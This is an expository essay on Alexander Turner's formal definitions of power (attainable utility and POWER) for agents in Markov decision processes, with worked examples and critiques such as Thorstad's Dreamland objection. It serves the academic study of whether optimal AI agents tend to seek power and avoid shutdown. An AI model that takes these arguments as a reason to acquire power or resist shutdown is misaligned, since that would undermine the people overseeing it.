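# Attainable Utility and Average Optimal Value as Definitions of Power

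## Goals, rewards and what an agent can attain

Average optimal value measures an agent's power as the average of how well the agent could do at each of many different goals, starting from its present state. Alexander Turner proposed the measure in 2019, along with a corrected version called POWER, which leaves out the reward of the present state and rescales the rest. Both are defined for Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes decisions one step at a time.

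The idea comes from ordinary speech, in which people say that money is power. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) took the saying at face value, since money helps a person achieve many goals, while physical restraint makes it harder to steer events in any direction. The companion post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, adds social standing, which a person can use in various ways, and the loss of a limb, which leaves a person less able to do things, all else being equal. One can judge all of these cases without knowing what the person wants, just as one can tell that money would help both a stamp collector and someone who hopes to found a hospital.

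Money is useful only in the right surroundings. In the same post's example, a traveller living alone near Alpha Centauri would get little from a stack of banknotes. On this account, power is therefore a property of an agent's whole position in the world, and a resource is whatever improves that position.

Philosophers call this the dispositional view. Sattarov's book *Power and Technology*, which the post cites, describes power on this view as a capacity or potential to bring about relevant social, political or moral outcomes. A capacity can go unused, so a miser who never spends any money still has the power it gives. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier post by Turner, notes that the Spanish *poder* and the French *pouvoir*, both words for power, also mean "to be able to". Turner's working definition, the ability to achieve goals in general, is wider than Sattarov's in one respect,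 because it doesn't require the outcomes to be relevant. This makes the idea much easier to put into mathematics, but it also means counting goals that no human being would care about.

### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a world as states, actions and the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to another. In the companion post's example, the video game Pac-Man, the state is the whole game screen and the actions are the player's moves. The model assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

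A reward function gives each state a number, and here it represents one goal an agent might have. For example, the reward function for the goal of being at the bakery could give the bakery 1 and every other place 0. Turner starts with an MDP that has no reward function, only states and the transitions between them, and then varies the reward function while keeping those transitions fixed.

Engineers also use rewards as a signal for training AI systems, and a trained system need not end up with the reward as its goal. Turner came to think that the companion post had blurred this distinction. In a note added in May 2023, Turner stood by the post's narrow technical claims but called its picture of reward functions in training cripplingly unrealistic. The definition of power does not depend on that picture, because it uses a reward function only to score how well an agent meets a possible goal.

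The last quantity needed is the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. Only the most immediate rewards matter much when γ is near 0, while rewards in the far future dominate as γ approaches 1.

### A world with five states

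A very small world is enough to show how these pieces fit together. The one below follows drawings in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the 2021 version of Turner's paper, with plain names in place of the symbols. Every action in it has a certain outcome, and there are three places where the agent might start:

- The **dead end** is a terminal state, one that the agent can never leave.
- At the **shuttle** the agent can stay put or step across to a second state, the **stopover**. Nobody can remain at the stopover; the only move from there leads back to the shuttle.
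- At the **fork** the agent can stay put or move to a second state, the **branch**, and stay there for good.

The shuttle and the fork each offer two actions and give access to one further state. The agent can stay in the fork's branch but can only visit the shuttle's stopover.

To account for that difference, Turner looks at the paths an agent can take from a state. A policy's visit distribution is the discounted number of times it visits each state from a given start. A visit at step 0 counts as 1, a visit at step 1 as γ, a visit at step 2 as γ², and so on. If an agent starts at the shuttle and alternates between shuttle and stopover, it is at the shuttle at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the shuttle's discounted count is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²). The agent is at the stopover on the odd-numbered steps, so the stopover's count is γ/(1−γ²).

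| Start and policy | Discounted visits | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end, stay | dead end 1/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Shuttle, stay | shuttle 1/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Shuttle, alternate | shuttle 1/(1−γ²), stopover γ/(1−γ²) | 5.26 and 4.74 |
| Fork, stay | fork 1/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Fork, move | fork 1, branch γ/(1−γ) | 1 and 9 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A visit distribution is therefore not a probability distribution, despite its name. The policy divides this fixed total of visits among the states, but the world limits which divisions are possible. An agent at the fork can give the branch 9 of its 10 visits, while an agent at the shuttle cannot give the stopover as many as 5.

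In larger worlds, the same count can be computed with a matrix. Let T be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities between states under a given policy. Then T² gives the probabilities for two steps, T³ gives those for three, and the sum I + γT + γ²T² + … equals the inverse of I − γT, where I is the identity matrix. The row of that inverse for the starting state is the visit distribution. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the entries are expected counts. When outcomes are certain and there are finitely many states, the agent eventually returns to a state it has already visited, whatever its policy, and then repeats the same loop forever.

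### Optimal value as a dot product

Suppose the agent follows some policy and collects the reward of each state it passes through, discounted for delay. One could add these rewards up in order of time. One could also sort them by state, and then each state's reward appears once, multiplied by the discounted number of visits to that state. The total is the same either way. So the value of a policy is the dot product of two lists of numbers, the visit distribution f and the reward vector r:

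value of a policy = f(1) × r(1) + f(2) × r(2) + … = f · r

with one term for each state. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from there, and that is simply the largest of these dot products:

optimal value = the maximum of f · r over all visit distributions f available from the state

This formulation predates Turner, but it is useful here because it separates the world from the goal. The set of available visit distributions depends on the map, the starting state and the discount rate, while the reward vector depends only on the goal. One can therefore keep the set fixed and vary the goal freely.

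Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal gives a reward of 0.2 at the shuttle and the fork, 0.8 at the stopover and the branch, and 0.5 at the dead end. An agent at the fork can stay and earn 10 × 0.2 = 2, or move to the branch and earn 1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.4, which is the optimal value. At the shuttle, staying also earns 2, but alternating with the stopover earns about 4.84. The dead end allows only one policy, and its optimal value is 5, slightly higher than the shuttle's. The fork's optimal value is much higher than the shuttle's because the agent can stay at the branch but not at the stopover.

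If the rewards are swapped, so that the shuttle and the fork give 0.8 and the stopover and the branch give 0.2, an agent starting at the shuttle or the fork does best to stay there. Both states then have an optimal value of 8, so the extra freedom at the fork adds nothing for this goal. For a goal that gives the dead end 1 and every other state 0, the dead end has an optimal value of 10, while the shuttle and the fork have 0. No state has the highest optimal value for every goal, so a single number for power needs some way of combining goals.

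Some paths matter for no goal. If an extra arrow led from the branch back to the fork, the agent could also alternate between the two. The resulting visit distribution would be a weighted average of the ones for staying and moving, with a weight of 1/(1+γ) on moving. Its dot product with any reward vector would lie between the other two, or equal them, so it could never be strictly the highest. Turner calls such a path dominated, and compares it to taking half chocolate and half bananas when one already knows how much each is worth. Alternating is not redundant for an agent at the shuttle, because it lacks the better option of going and staying. The number of actions or available paths is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can achieve.

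### Could do and is doing

Turner calls the everyday version of optimal value "attainable utility", meaning how well an agent could do at a given goal from its present position. *Towards a New Impact Measure* explains it with money. The attainable amount is the additional dollars a person could get within a year by acting optimally, as distinct from the dollars the person already has.

Current reward and optimal value also differ in the small world. Under the first goal above, an agent in the dead end collects 0.5 at every step, while an agent at the fork has just collected 0.2. The agent at the fork has the lower current reward but the higher optimal value, 7.4 against 5. If it then stays at the fork forever, it will earn only 2, but its optimal value at the start was still 7.4.

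*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses "attainable utility" and "optimal value function" interchangeably. The earlier post's version differs a little because it scores whole histories of actions and observations, looks a limited number of steps ahead, and relies on the agent's own model of what would happen. It also sets every goal's attainable utility to zero once someone switches the agent off. In an MDP, by contrast, being switched off is another terminal state with its own reward, like the dead end, so attainable utility is high for a goal that gives that state a high reward. Average optimal value uses the MDP version.

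Turner developed attainable utility to explain why events matter to people. *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of posts under Turner's AI Alignment Forum username, treats an event as a big deal for an agent when it changes how well the agent can get what it wants. One post in the series, *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019), contrasts a traffic jam, which matters to late commuters and hardly anyone else, with the sun exploding, which matters to almost any agent on Earth. The jam lowers attainable utility for a few goals. Lowering it for nearly all goals, as the explosion does, is what one would ordinarily call a loss of power.

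In the comments under *Attainable Utility Theory*, another post in the series, a reader raised the case of a taxi driver who does not mind where the next passenger wants to go. Hearing the address changes what the driver will do for the next half hour but not how well the driver can do, so Turner counted it as news without impact. The commenter objected that "how well" puts every change on a scale from worse to better, when a life can change a great deal without becoming either. Turner replied that one can reasonably study how much plans change, but that this is a different subject. His answer seems fair, but it means that anything built on attainable utility will treat two positions as equal when they offer quite different futures that score the same.

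The work on power grew out of an unexplained result in the work on impact. By the summer of 2018, Turner was working on attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI agent for changing its attainable utilities for a set of other goals. The method worked in small tests even when those goals were chosen at random, and Turner recalled on the AI safety podcast AXRP having no formal explanation for this. The search for one led to the first version of the power paper, which appeared online in December 2019. A version with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli followed at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), brought the two lines of work together.

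A definition of power identifies the positions from which an agent can do more. A theorem about power-seeking has to show that most goals give an agent reason to move to those positions, which is not always true. In an example Turner gave on AXRP, an agent can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. It would gain a little power by stopping to upgrade its teleporter, but for most destinations it does better to leave at once. The theorem also depends on the definition of power it uses. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but only on certain natural ways of characterising power.

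## Which goals are counted

POWER is an average over goals, so it depends on which goals go into the average. The reward distribution D, a probability distribution over reward functions, says how much weight each goal gets:

POWER of s under D = (1−γ)/γ × the average over D of [optimal value of s − reward at s]

An agent's discounted visits from the next step onwards add up to γ/(1−γ), and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ scales that total to 1. For a single goal, the result is therefore a weighted mean of future rewards under the policy that maximizes this mean. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

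*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* requires only that the rewards in D stay within some bounds, so D can contain a single goal. Suppose that goal is to be in the dead end of the five-state world, with a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The dead end then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, while the shuttle and the fork have 0. The table shows this case and the other four goals of the same kind, with γ = 0.9.

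| The only goal in D | Dead end | Shuttle | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the dead end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be at the shuttle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Be at the stopover | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Be at the fork | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Be at the branch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Turner and colleagues raise this case and ask in what sense a terminal state could then have less POWER than a state with options. A claim that one state has more POWER than another is incomplete until someone specifies which goals are in D. One can look for a D that favours no particular goal, or for comparisons that hold under many different D.

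### Independent rewards

The usual choice for D is an IID distribution, which draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution X. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, D is the maximum-entropy distribution for rewards in that range, meaning it assumes the least about them.

Under this D, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of a single uniform draw. The fork has a POWER of 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws, because an agent there can settle in the better of two states. The shuttle has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can visit the better stopover only on every other step. The fork therefore ranks highest, followed by the shuttle and then the dead end, as most people would expect.

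Turner's thesis gives lower and upper limits on a state's POWER under an IID distribution. The lower limit is the mean of X. If X is continuous and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, a state's POWER equals this limit only when the agent's choices don't affect its visits to states. The upper limit is the mean of the highest of n draws from X, where n is the number of states. A state has this much POWER only if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. For five states with rewards uniform on [0, 1], the upper limit is 5/6.

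IID rewards are neutral between the states on a given list, since swapping the names of any two states leaves D unchanged. But which of two states has more POWER can depend on the shape of X. For example, suppose γ = 0.8. At a crossroads, the agent can spend one step at any of ten inns, after which every road ends in the same terminal town. At a ferry, it can choose between two terminal towns. With uniform rewards, the crossroads has a POWER of 0.2 × 10/11 + 0.8 × 1/2, about 0.58, and the ferry has 0.67. If each state instead has a reward of 1 with a probability of 1%, and 0 otherwise, the crossroads has about 0.027 and the ferry about 0.020. The order reverses because rewards are now so rare that ten chances at a brief reward add more POWER than a second chance at a lasting one.

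### Splitting a state

Under IID rewards, POWER also depends on how finely the states are described. Suppose the dead end in the five-state world contains a lamp that the agent can switch on and off, and a new description of the same world includes it. The single terminal state becomes two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. With uniform IID rewards, POWER there rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as at the fork. If the lamp has three settings, POWER rises to 3/4, which is higher than at the fork.

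Extra states do not always have this effect. If the lamp flickers at random and the agent can't control it, POWER stays at 1/2, because the agent's expected visits are the same whatever it does. The problem comes from distinctions that the agent can control but that would matter for hardly any goal.

Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* quotes a more drastic case, in which a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Different histories then always lead to different states, so the map becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same POWER. In another version of the objection, the "game over" state in Pac-Man is actually 5 googolplex different states, so dying keeps the most options open.

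Turner once accepted this objection but argues in the post that it is wrong. A real agent receives observations and outputs actions in a particular encoding, and that encoding and the task's dynamics together determine the MDP. The claim that Pac-Man's death is 5 googolplex states is therefore a claim about the encoding, and we can check that it is false.

I̶n̶v̶e̶n̶t̶e̶d̶ states are no longer a problem on this view, at least for a system whose encoding one can inspect.

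The reply helps less with a person, or with a machine that nobody has designed yet. Even a known encoding supplies only the list of states. Two game screens that differ by one pixel are two states, and under IID rewards they are no more likely to have similar rewards than a win and a loss are. The encoding determines which goals one can write down, but it gives no reason to spread D evenly over them.

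### Unequal and related rewards

A different D can undo the effect of a split. In one example in Turner's thesis, an agent chooses among three states and stays in the one it picks. Two of the states have uniform rewards, so the chance that the reward falls below a number v is v. For the third state that chance is v², which makes high rewards more likely. The starting state has a POWER of 4/5, compared with 3/4 if all three rewards were uniform.

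Four uniform rewards would also give 4/5, because the favoured state counts exactly as much as two ordinary ones. Its reward is distributed like the larger of two uniform draws, which falls below v with probability v². The same method works in reverse. If the reward of each lamp setting falls below v with probability √v, both fall below v with probability v, and the dead end is back at 1/2. But someone has to decide that the lamp should count for less, and D no longer treats all states alike.

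It seems more natural to let similar states have similar rewards. Suppose each lamp setting's reward is 0.9 times a draw shared by all the settings plus 0.1 times a draw of its own, with all the draws uniform. Two settings then give a POWER of 0.45 + 0.1 × 2/3, about 0.52. Even 99 settings give only about 0.55, well below the fork's 2/3. Turner also considers goals that depend only on a list of an outcome's features. If the lamp is not one of the features, its settings always have the same reward, and the split does not change POWER.

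*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses rewards of this kind for a different purpose, to set reference values for an AI system's performance. Its example is a grid that wraps round at the edges, with one cell to seek and one to avoid, both placed at random. The bonus around the sought cell falls off along a bell curve, and a penalty of the same shape surrounds the other cell. With the width used in the paper's illustration, the bonus is still 98% of its peak at a distance of one cell and 61% at five. Every cell has an average reward of zero, so the distribution favours no cell. It still depends on a choice of geometry, because someone has to decide which states are close together and how far a preference extends.

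### One-state goals

Another option is to weight all goals of the form "be in this state" equally. In the five-state world, POWER is then the average of each column in the table above: 0.20 for the dead end, 0.31 for the shuttle and 0.40 for the fork. This is close to counting the states an agent can reach, with a deduction for those it reaches late or cannot stay in.

Such goals fail to capture some kinds of freedom because each involves only one state. Imagine two towns where a traveller spends one step in one of two cafés and then stays permanently in one of two hotels. In the first town each café leads to its own hotel, while in the second both cafés lead to both hotels. For any one-state goal, the traveller does equally well in either town. With uniform IID rewards and γ at 1/2, POWER on arrival is about 0.62 in the first town and 0.67 in the second, because in the second the traveller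 can always combine the better café with the better hotel. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of maps to criticise empowerment, a rival measure that counts reachable states in simple worlds.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) considers single terminal states as goals but rejects them because they are too specific for a complex world with several agents and work poorly when someone refines the model. The lamp example shows the second problem. Once the lamp splits the dead end into two states, "be in the dead end" is no longer a one-state goal, and two narrower goals replace it. With equal weight on all six goals, the dead end ties with the fork.

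### Likely goals

D can also describe what someone believes about a real agent's goals. Turner and colleagues allow for this reading and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which a uniform D does not reflect. A D of this kind is meant to be accurate rather than neutral.

If D accurately reflects the goals agents are likely to have, POWER becomes a worse measure of the ability to achieve goals in general. Suppose nearly every robot of a certain make has the goal of sitting in its charging dock. The dock then has very high POWER, even if a robot can do nothing else once it is there. This is a realistic version of the dead-end case. Two agents in identical positions could also differ in POWER because people expect them to want different things. A compromise would be to give more weight to goals with short descriptions, but then POWER would depend on the language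 used to describe them.

### How far a change of goals can move POWER

Choosing D would hardly be workable if small changes in it could produce large changes in POWER. Several results in Turner's thesis limit this problem.

POWER is linear in mixtures of reward distributions. If D gives weight θ to one distribution and 1−θ to another, a state's POWER under D is the average of its POWER under each, weighted by θ and 1−θ. Suppose D puts weight θ on the dead-end goal and the rest on uniform IID rewards. The dead end then has a POWER of 1/2 + θ/2, and the fork has 2/3 × (1−θ). These are equal at θ = 1/7, and above that weight the dead end has more POWER. The dead end overtakes the shuttle at a lower weight, about 8% when γ is 0.9. A single odd goal therefore needs substantial, but not extreme, weight to change the ranking. Linearity also means that if one state has more POWER than another under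 two distributions, it has more under every mixture of them.

For changes that are not simple mixtures, the total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of goals, and it runs from 0 to 1. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a state's POWER differs between the two distributions by at most this distance.

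Shifting 10% of the weight in the uniform IID reward distribution to the dead-end goal gives a total variation distance of 0.1, because the uniform distribution gives any single goal a probability of zero. The dead end's POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the fork's falls from 0.67 to 0.60, both within the limit. The limit cannot be tightened in general. If one distribution contains only the goal that gives every state 1, and the other only the goal that gives every state 0, the distance and the difference in POWER are both 1. Under uniform IID rewards, the fork's POWER is 1/6 higher than the dead end's. Each can change by at most the total variation distance, so the fork still has more POWER under any D that is less than 1/12 from the uniform distribution.

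Total variation distance ignores how similar two goals are. For example, one D might have a single goal that gives the dead end a reward of 1, and another D a single goal that gives it 0.98, with 0 elsewhere in both. These distributions are almost the same, but their total variation distance is 1 because they have no goal in common.

The Wasserstein-1 distance handles this better. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread over the possible reward functions, this distance is the least average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other. The distance between two reward functions is the sum, over all states, of the differences in reward. For the two goals just described, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.02. Turner proves that, for bounded rewards, the difference in POWER is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance. In this example, the difference in POWER at the dead end is exactly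 0.02.

This bound is often loose. Raising all five rewards by 0.01 produces a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.05 but raises POWER by 0.01. Since POWER is an average of weighted means of the rewards, it cannot change by more than the largest change in any one state's reward, however many states there are.

Unlike POWER, optimality probability, the chance under D that a given action is optimal, can change sharply when D changes slightly. Suppose the only goal gives 0.01 to the shuttle. Moving that 0.01 to the stopover changes D by a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.02 and the shuttle's POWER by about 0.005, but the probability that staying at the shuttle is optimal drops from 1 to 0.

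### Comparing every relabelling

None of these bounds rules out the D that contains only the dead-end goal. To address that case, Turner and colleagues take any D and relabel it by permuting the states, so that the same rewards are assigned to different states. They then compare two states under every distinct relabelled version of D and ask which state has more POWER in more of these versions, a comparison they describe as a vote.

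For the dead-end goal, the relabelled versions are the five rows of the table. The fork scores higher than the dead end in two rows, lower in one, and the same in two. The shuttle also scores higher than the dead end in two rows and lower in one. The fork and the shuttle each score higher than the other in two rows, but other goals separate them. The earlier goal with two rewards of 0.2, two of 0.8 and one of 0.5 has 30 relabelled versions. With γ at 0.9, the fork scores higher in 15 of them, the shuttle scores higher in 9, and they tie in 6.

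Whatever D one starts from, at least as many versions of it give the fork more POWER as give the shuttle more. If the shuttle is swapped with the fork and the stopover with the branch, an agent can do at least as well from the fork as it could from the shuttle before the swap. So if the shuttle has more POWER under some version of D, the fork has more under the swapped version. Different versions have different swapped partners, so each version that favours the shuttle is matched by a separate one that favours the fork. Turner and colleagues prove that a first state has this advantage over a second whenever the visit distributions available at the first include a relabelled copy of all those that matter at the second.

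This partly answers the single-goal objection. Anyone who offers the dead-end goal as a counterexample must also consider its relabelled versions, and more of those favor the alternative than favor the dead end. The result holds for every bounded D, so there is no need to defend a particular choice. If D is IID, every relabelling gives back the same D, and the result is an ordinary comparison of POWER.

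The vote compares states two at a time, so the results may not combine into a ranking that holds under many goals. In the table, the shuttle beats the dead end under the shuttle and stopover goals, and the fork beats the shuttle under the fork and branch goals. But no row has the fork strictly above the shuttle and the shuttle strictly above the dead end.

Knowing that most goals favour one side also reveals little about the margin. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) measures how many times larger the winning side is, but for an agent's choices instead of POWER. In its Pac-Man example, death is worth 10, a cherry 5 and an apple 0. Of the six ways to assign these values to the three outcomes, two make death best and four make survival best, a margin of two to one. For IID goals in this example, that corresponds to a probability of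 at least 2/3 that survival is best.

### What equal counting assumes

The result still depends on which states are listed. If the lamp in the dead end has three settings, there are seven one-state goals, of which three favour the dead end and two favour the fork. Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the shutdown state in one of Turner's examples with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument favours entering it.

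Thorstad says defenders of the argument can accept this, in which case engineers could make shutdown attractive by adding sheep. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, and so treat the whole network much like a single shutdown state. He has some sympathy with the second reply, which does seem better. But it implies that the rewards in Dreamland are related, and that relabellings which scatter them at random should count for less.

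In ordinary speech, a claim about "most" distributions holds for the greater part of all distributions, but the vote counts only the relabelled versions of one D at a time. To get the ordinary meaning, one would put a broad prior over all possible D and ask how probable it is that the fork has more POWER than the shuttle. With finitely many states, this probability is well defined under any such prior.

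Finding the prior is difficult. The space of all D has infinitely many dimensions, and no uniform distribution exists on it. One could draw a single goal uniformly and let D consist of that goal alone, but this only measures how often the fork wins for a random goal. One could use a Dirichlet process, a standard way of drawing random distributions around a chosen centre, but somebody has to choose the centre, and the process produces only distributions concentrated on a list of separate goals. Treating reward functions as the same when they always lead to the same behaviour would shrink the space, but one would still have to choose a prior on what remained. Averaging POWER over the random D doesn't help either, because POWER is linear in mixtures and the average is therefore the POWER under one combined D.

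The missing prior may matter less than it seems. Suppose a prior over distributions is symmetric between states, meaning that every D is as probable as each of its relabelled versions. The swapping argument then applies to the prior as a whole, and the fork is at least as likely to beat the shuttle as to lose to it. Any broad prior with this symmetry supports the result of the vote, so the disagreement is about the symmetry. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also relies on this symmetry, because it draws random goals from a distribution that relabelling leaves unchanged.

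The symmetry is hard to defend for many sensible distributions. On the grid with one cell to seek and one to avoid, neighbouring cells have similar rewards. Almost every relabelling breaks this pattern by scattering the high rewards across the grid, yet each scattered version counts as much as the original. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some relabelled versions may be more likely than others in practice.

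Thorstad supports this point with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who prefers robbery, but it does not follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of relabellings that favour a crime without making him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is largely true of an intelligent system that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

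This objection is strong against using the vote to forecast what agents will want, but weaker against the definition of POWER, which measures how well an agent could do at various goals whether or not anyone has them. A prisoner lacks power even if every prisoner likes the cell. For that purpose, equal counting can be defended as a convention about which goals matter. It still needs a list of states that can reasonably be treated equally, and the lamp and Dreamland examples show how easily a list can fail to meet that requirement.

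Turner and Tadepalli's later version of the vote can count only a set of allowed goals and ignore any relabelling that falls outside it. The proof then also requires that, for each allowed goal that favours the smaller set of options, the swapped goals that favour the larger set are allowed too. On the grid, shifting the whole pattern by a few cells would meet this requirement, since neighbours stay neighbours. Swapping two distant cells usually would not, and any comparison that depended on such swaps would no longer be proved.

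## How the scale of rewards weighs one goal against another

A reward distribution sets both the size of each goal's rewards and the goal's probability. Since POWER is an average, a goal with large rewards affects it more than an equally probable goal with small ones. Turner's requirement that rewards be bounded keeps the average finite, but a bound of a million still lets one goal outweigh all the others.

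### Rescaling every goal together

Suppose someone multiplies every reward of every goal in D by the same positive number m and then adds the same number b. Turner proves that each state's POWER changes in the same way:

new POWER = m × old POWER + b

For a single goal, POWER is a weighted mean of future rewards, so multiplying every reward by m multiplies POWER by m, and adding b to every reward raises POWER by b. Neither change affects which policy is best.

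With γ at 0.9 and uniform IID rewards between 0 and 1, the dead end in the five-state world has a POWER of 0.50, the shuttle 0.59 and the fork 0.67. If the rewards are rescaled to run from −10 to 10 (m = 20, b = −10), the three figures become 0, 1.75 and 3.33. The order stays the same, and the fork's lead over the dead end is still 1.9 times the shuttle's. But the fork has a third more POWER than the dead end only on the first scale, because on the second the dead end's POWER is 0. As with temperatures in Celsius, differences between POWER values can be compared, but ratios of the values themselves are not meaningful.

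Arbitrary units are also a problem for Turner's attainable utility preservation. Its penalty is the total change in the agent's attainable utilities, divided by the total attainable utility the agent would have if it did nothing. Dividing by this total removes a scale that all the goals share, but not a difference in scale between them. Suppose there are two goals, each with an attainable utility of 5 if the agent does nothing, and an action lowers the first to 4. The penalty is 1/10, and it stays at 1/10 if both goals' rewards are ten times as large. If only the first goal's rewards are ten times as large, the penalty rises to 10/55, or about 0.18.

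### Rescaling one goal

In a simple example, a library and a workshop are both terminal states, and two goals are equally likely. One goal gives the library a reward of 1 and every other state 0, and the other does the same for the workshop. Each room earns 1 under one goal and 0 under the other, so each has a POWER of 1/2. Multiplying the workshop goal's rewards by ten raises the workshop's POWER to 5, while the library's stays at 1/2.

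An agent would act the same way whether its rewards were 1 or 10. In a hall with a door to each room, an agent with the workshop goal would still go to the workshop, and one with the library goal to the library. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant preserves the order of all policies. So even an agent's complete ranking of policies could not show which of the two reward scales it had.

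Adding a constant to one goal's rewards shifts the POWER of every state by the same amount, so unlike multiplying those rewards, it doesn't affect comparisons between states. If the workshop goal gives every state 3 more reward, the POWER of both rooms rises by 1.5 and the gap between them is unchanged.

Multiplying a goal's rewards has the same effect on how states rank as multiplying its probability. POWER is linear in mixtures, so each of finitely many goals contributes its probability times the POWER a state would have if that goal were the only one. Doubling either a goal's probability or its rewards doubles this contribution. Probabilities must add up to 1, so doubling the workshop goal's weight relative to the library goal's means giving them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The library then has a POWER of 1/3 and the workshop 2/3. If both probabilities stay at 1/2 and the workshop goal's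 rewards are doubled instead, the library has a POWER of 1/2 and the workshop 1. These values are all one and a half times the earlier ones, so every ranking is the same.

The average alone doesn't show whether a goal has a large influence because it is likely or because its rewards are on a large scale. Even if all goals in D are equally likely, those with larger rewards can count for more.

Even uniform IID rewards weight goals unequally in this sense. An agent at the fork can choose the larger of two rewards, which equals their mean plus half the gap between them. The fork's lead of 1/6 over the dead end is therefore half the average gap. The gap is greater than 1/2 for only a quarter of goals, but these goals produce half of the lead. Goals with a very small gap contribute almost nothing, even though they also rank one reward above the other.

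Nonlinear changes to the reward scale, such as squaring, can change what an agent should do, whereas multiplying every reward by ten leaves its goals the same. For example, an agent should prefer a certain reward of 0.6 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. After squaring, the certain reward is only 0.36 and the gamble still averages 0.5, so the agent should prefer the gamble. Squaring uniform rewards also lowers the dead end's POWER from 1/2 to 1/3 and the fork's from 2/3 to 1/2.

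### Putting goals on a common scale

For the probabilities in D alone to determine how much each goal counts, some rule must set the scale of each goal's rewards. The simplest rule is to keep every reward between 0 and 1. This limits how much a goal can count but does not make goals count equally, since a goal with rewards between 0 and 0.1 also satisfies the rule. One could rescale each goal so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1, but then a single state can set the scale. Suppose a goal gives one town a reward of 0.4, another town 0.6, and an unreachable volcano −1,000. After rescaling, the two towns' rewards differ by only about 0.0002, so the goal hardly affects any comparison between them.

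Limits on rewards also don't account for how long an agent can collect them. When γ is 0.9, the goal of being at the stopover gives no state a POWER above 0.53, while the goal of being at the branch gives the fork a POWER of 1. Both goals have rewards from 0 to 1, but the branch goal can change the average about twice as much as the stopover goal.

**Best and worst attainable value.** A second rule sets the scale by the best and worst values an agent can attain. Turner uses it to measure regret, the value an agent loses by not following the best policy. His proportional regret divides this loss by the gap between the best and worst values any policy can earn from the starting state, so it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, whatever the units. The older practice of dividing by the best value alone lacks this fixed scale. If the best policy is worth 10, a policy worth 5 has a relative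 regret of 50%, but if every policy's value rises by 90, the same loss is only 5%.

Applying the rule to power requires using the same reference points at every state for a given goal, such as the best and worst values attainable anywhere in the world. If each state were scored against its own best and worst values, optimal value would be 1 at every state where the agent has any choice that matters. But shared reference points make a state's score depend on places the agent may never reach. Suppose the world also contains a great library, inaccessible from the ordinary one, to which the library goal gives a reward of 10. The workshop's POWER stays at 0.5, but the ordinary library's falls from 0.5 to 0.05, even though an agent there can do exactly what it could before.

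This rule also magnifies trivial preferences. A goal that rewards one brand of biscuit slightly more than another, and everything else equally, counts as much as a goal that rewards food over starvation. A goal that rewards everything equally has no gap to divide by, so Turner sets its proportional regret to 0 by convention.

A third possibility is to divide each goal's rewards by their standard deviation across the states. For example, an environment might have ten rooms, all terminal, and two equally likely goals. The first goal gives Room 1 a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The second gives Rooms 2 to 6 a reward of 2 each and the rest 0.

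| Scale | POWER of Room 1 | POWER of Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards as given | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worst room 0, best room 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 1.67 | 1 |

Room 2 has more POWER on the first scale, the rooms tie on the second, and Room 1 has more on the third. Dividing by the spread favours goals that few states satisfy. It also brings back the problem of the lamp in the dead end, because the spread depends on how finely someone describes the world. If someone redescribes Room 1 as five states, all equally good for the first goal, the rooms tie on the third scale too.

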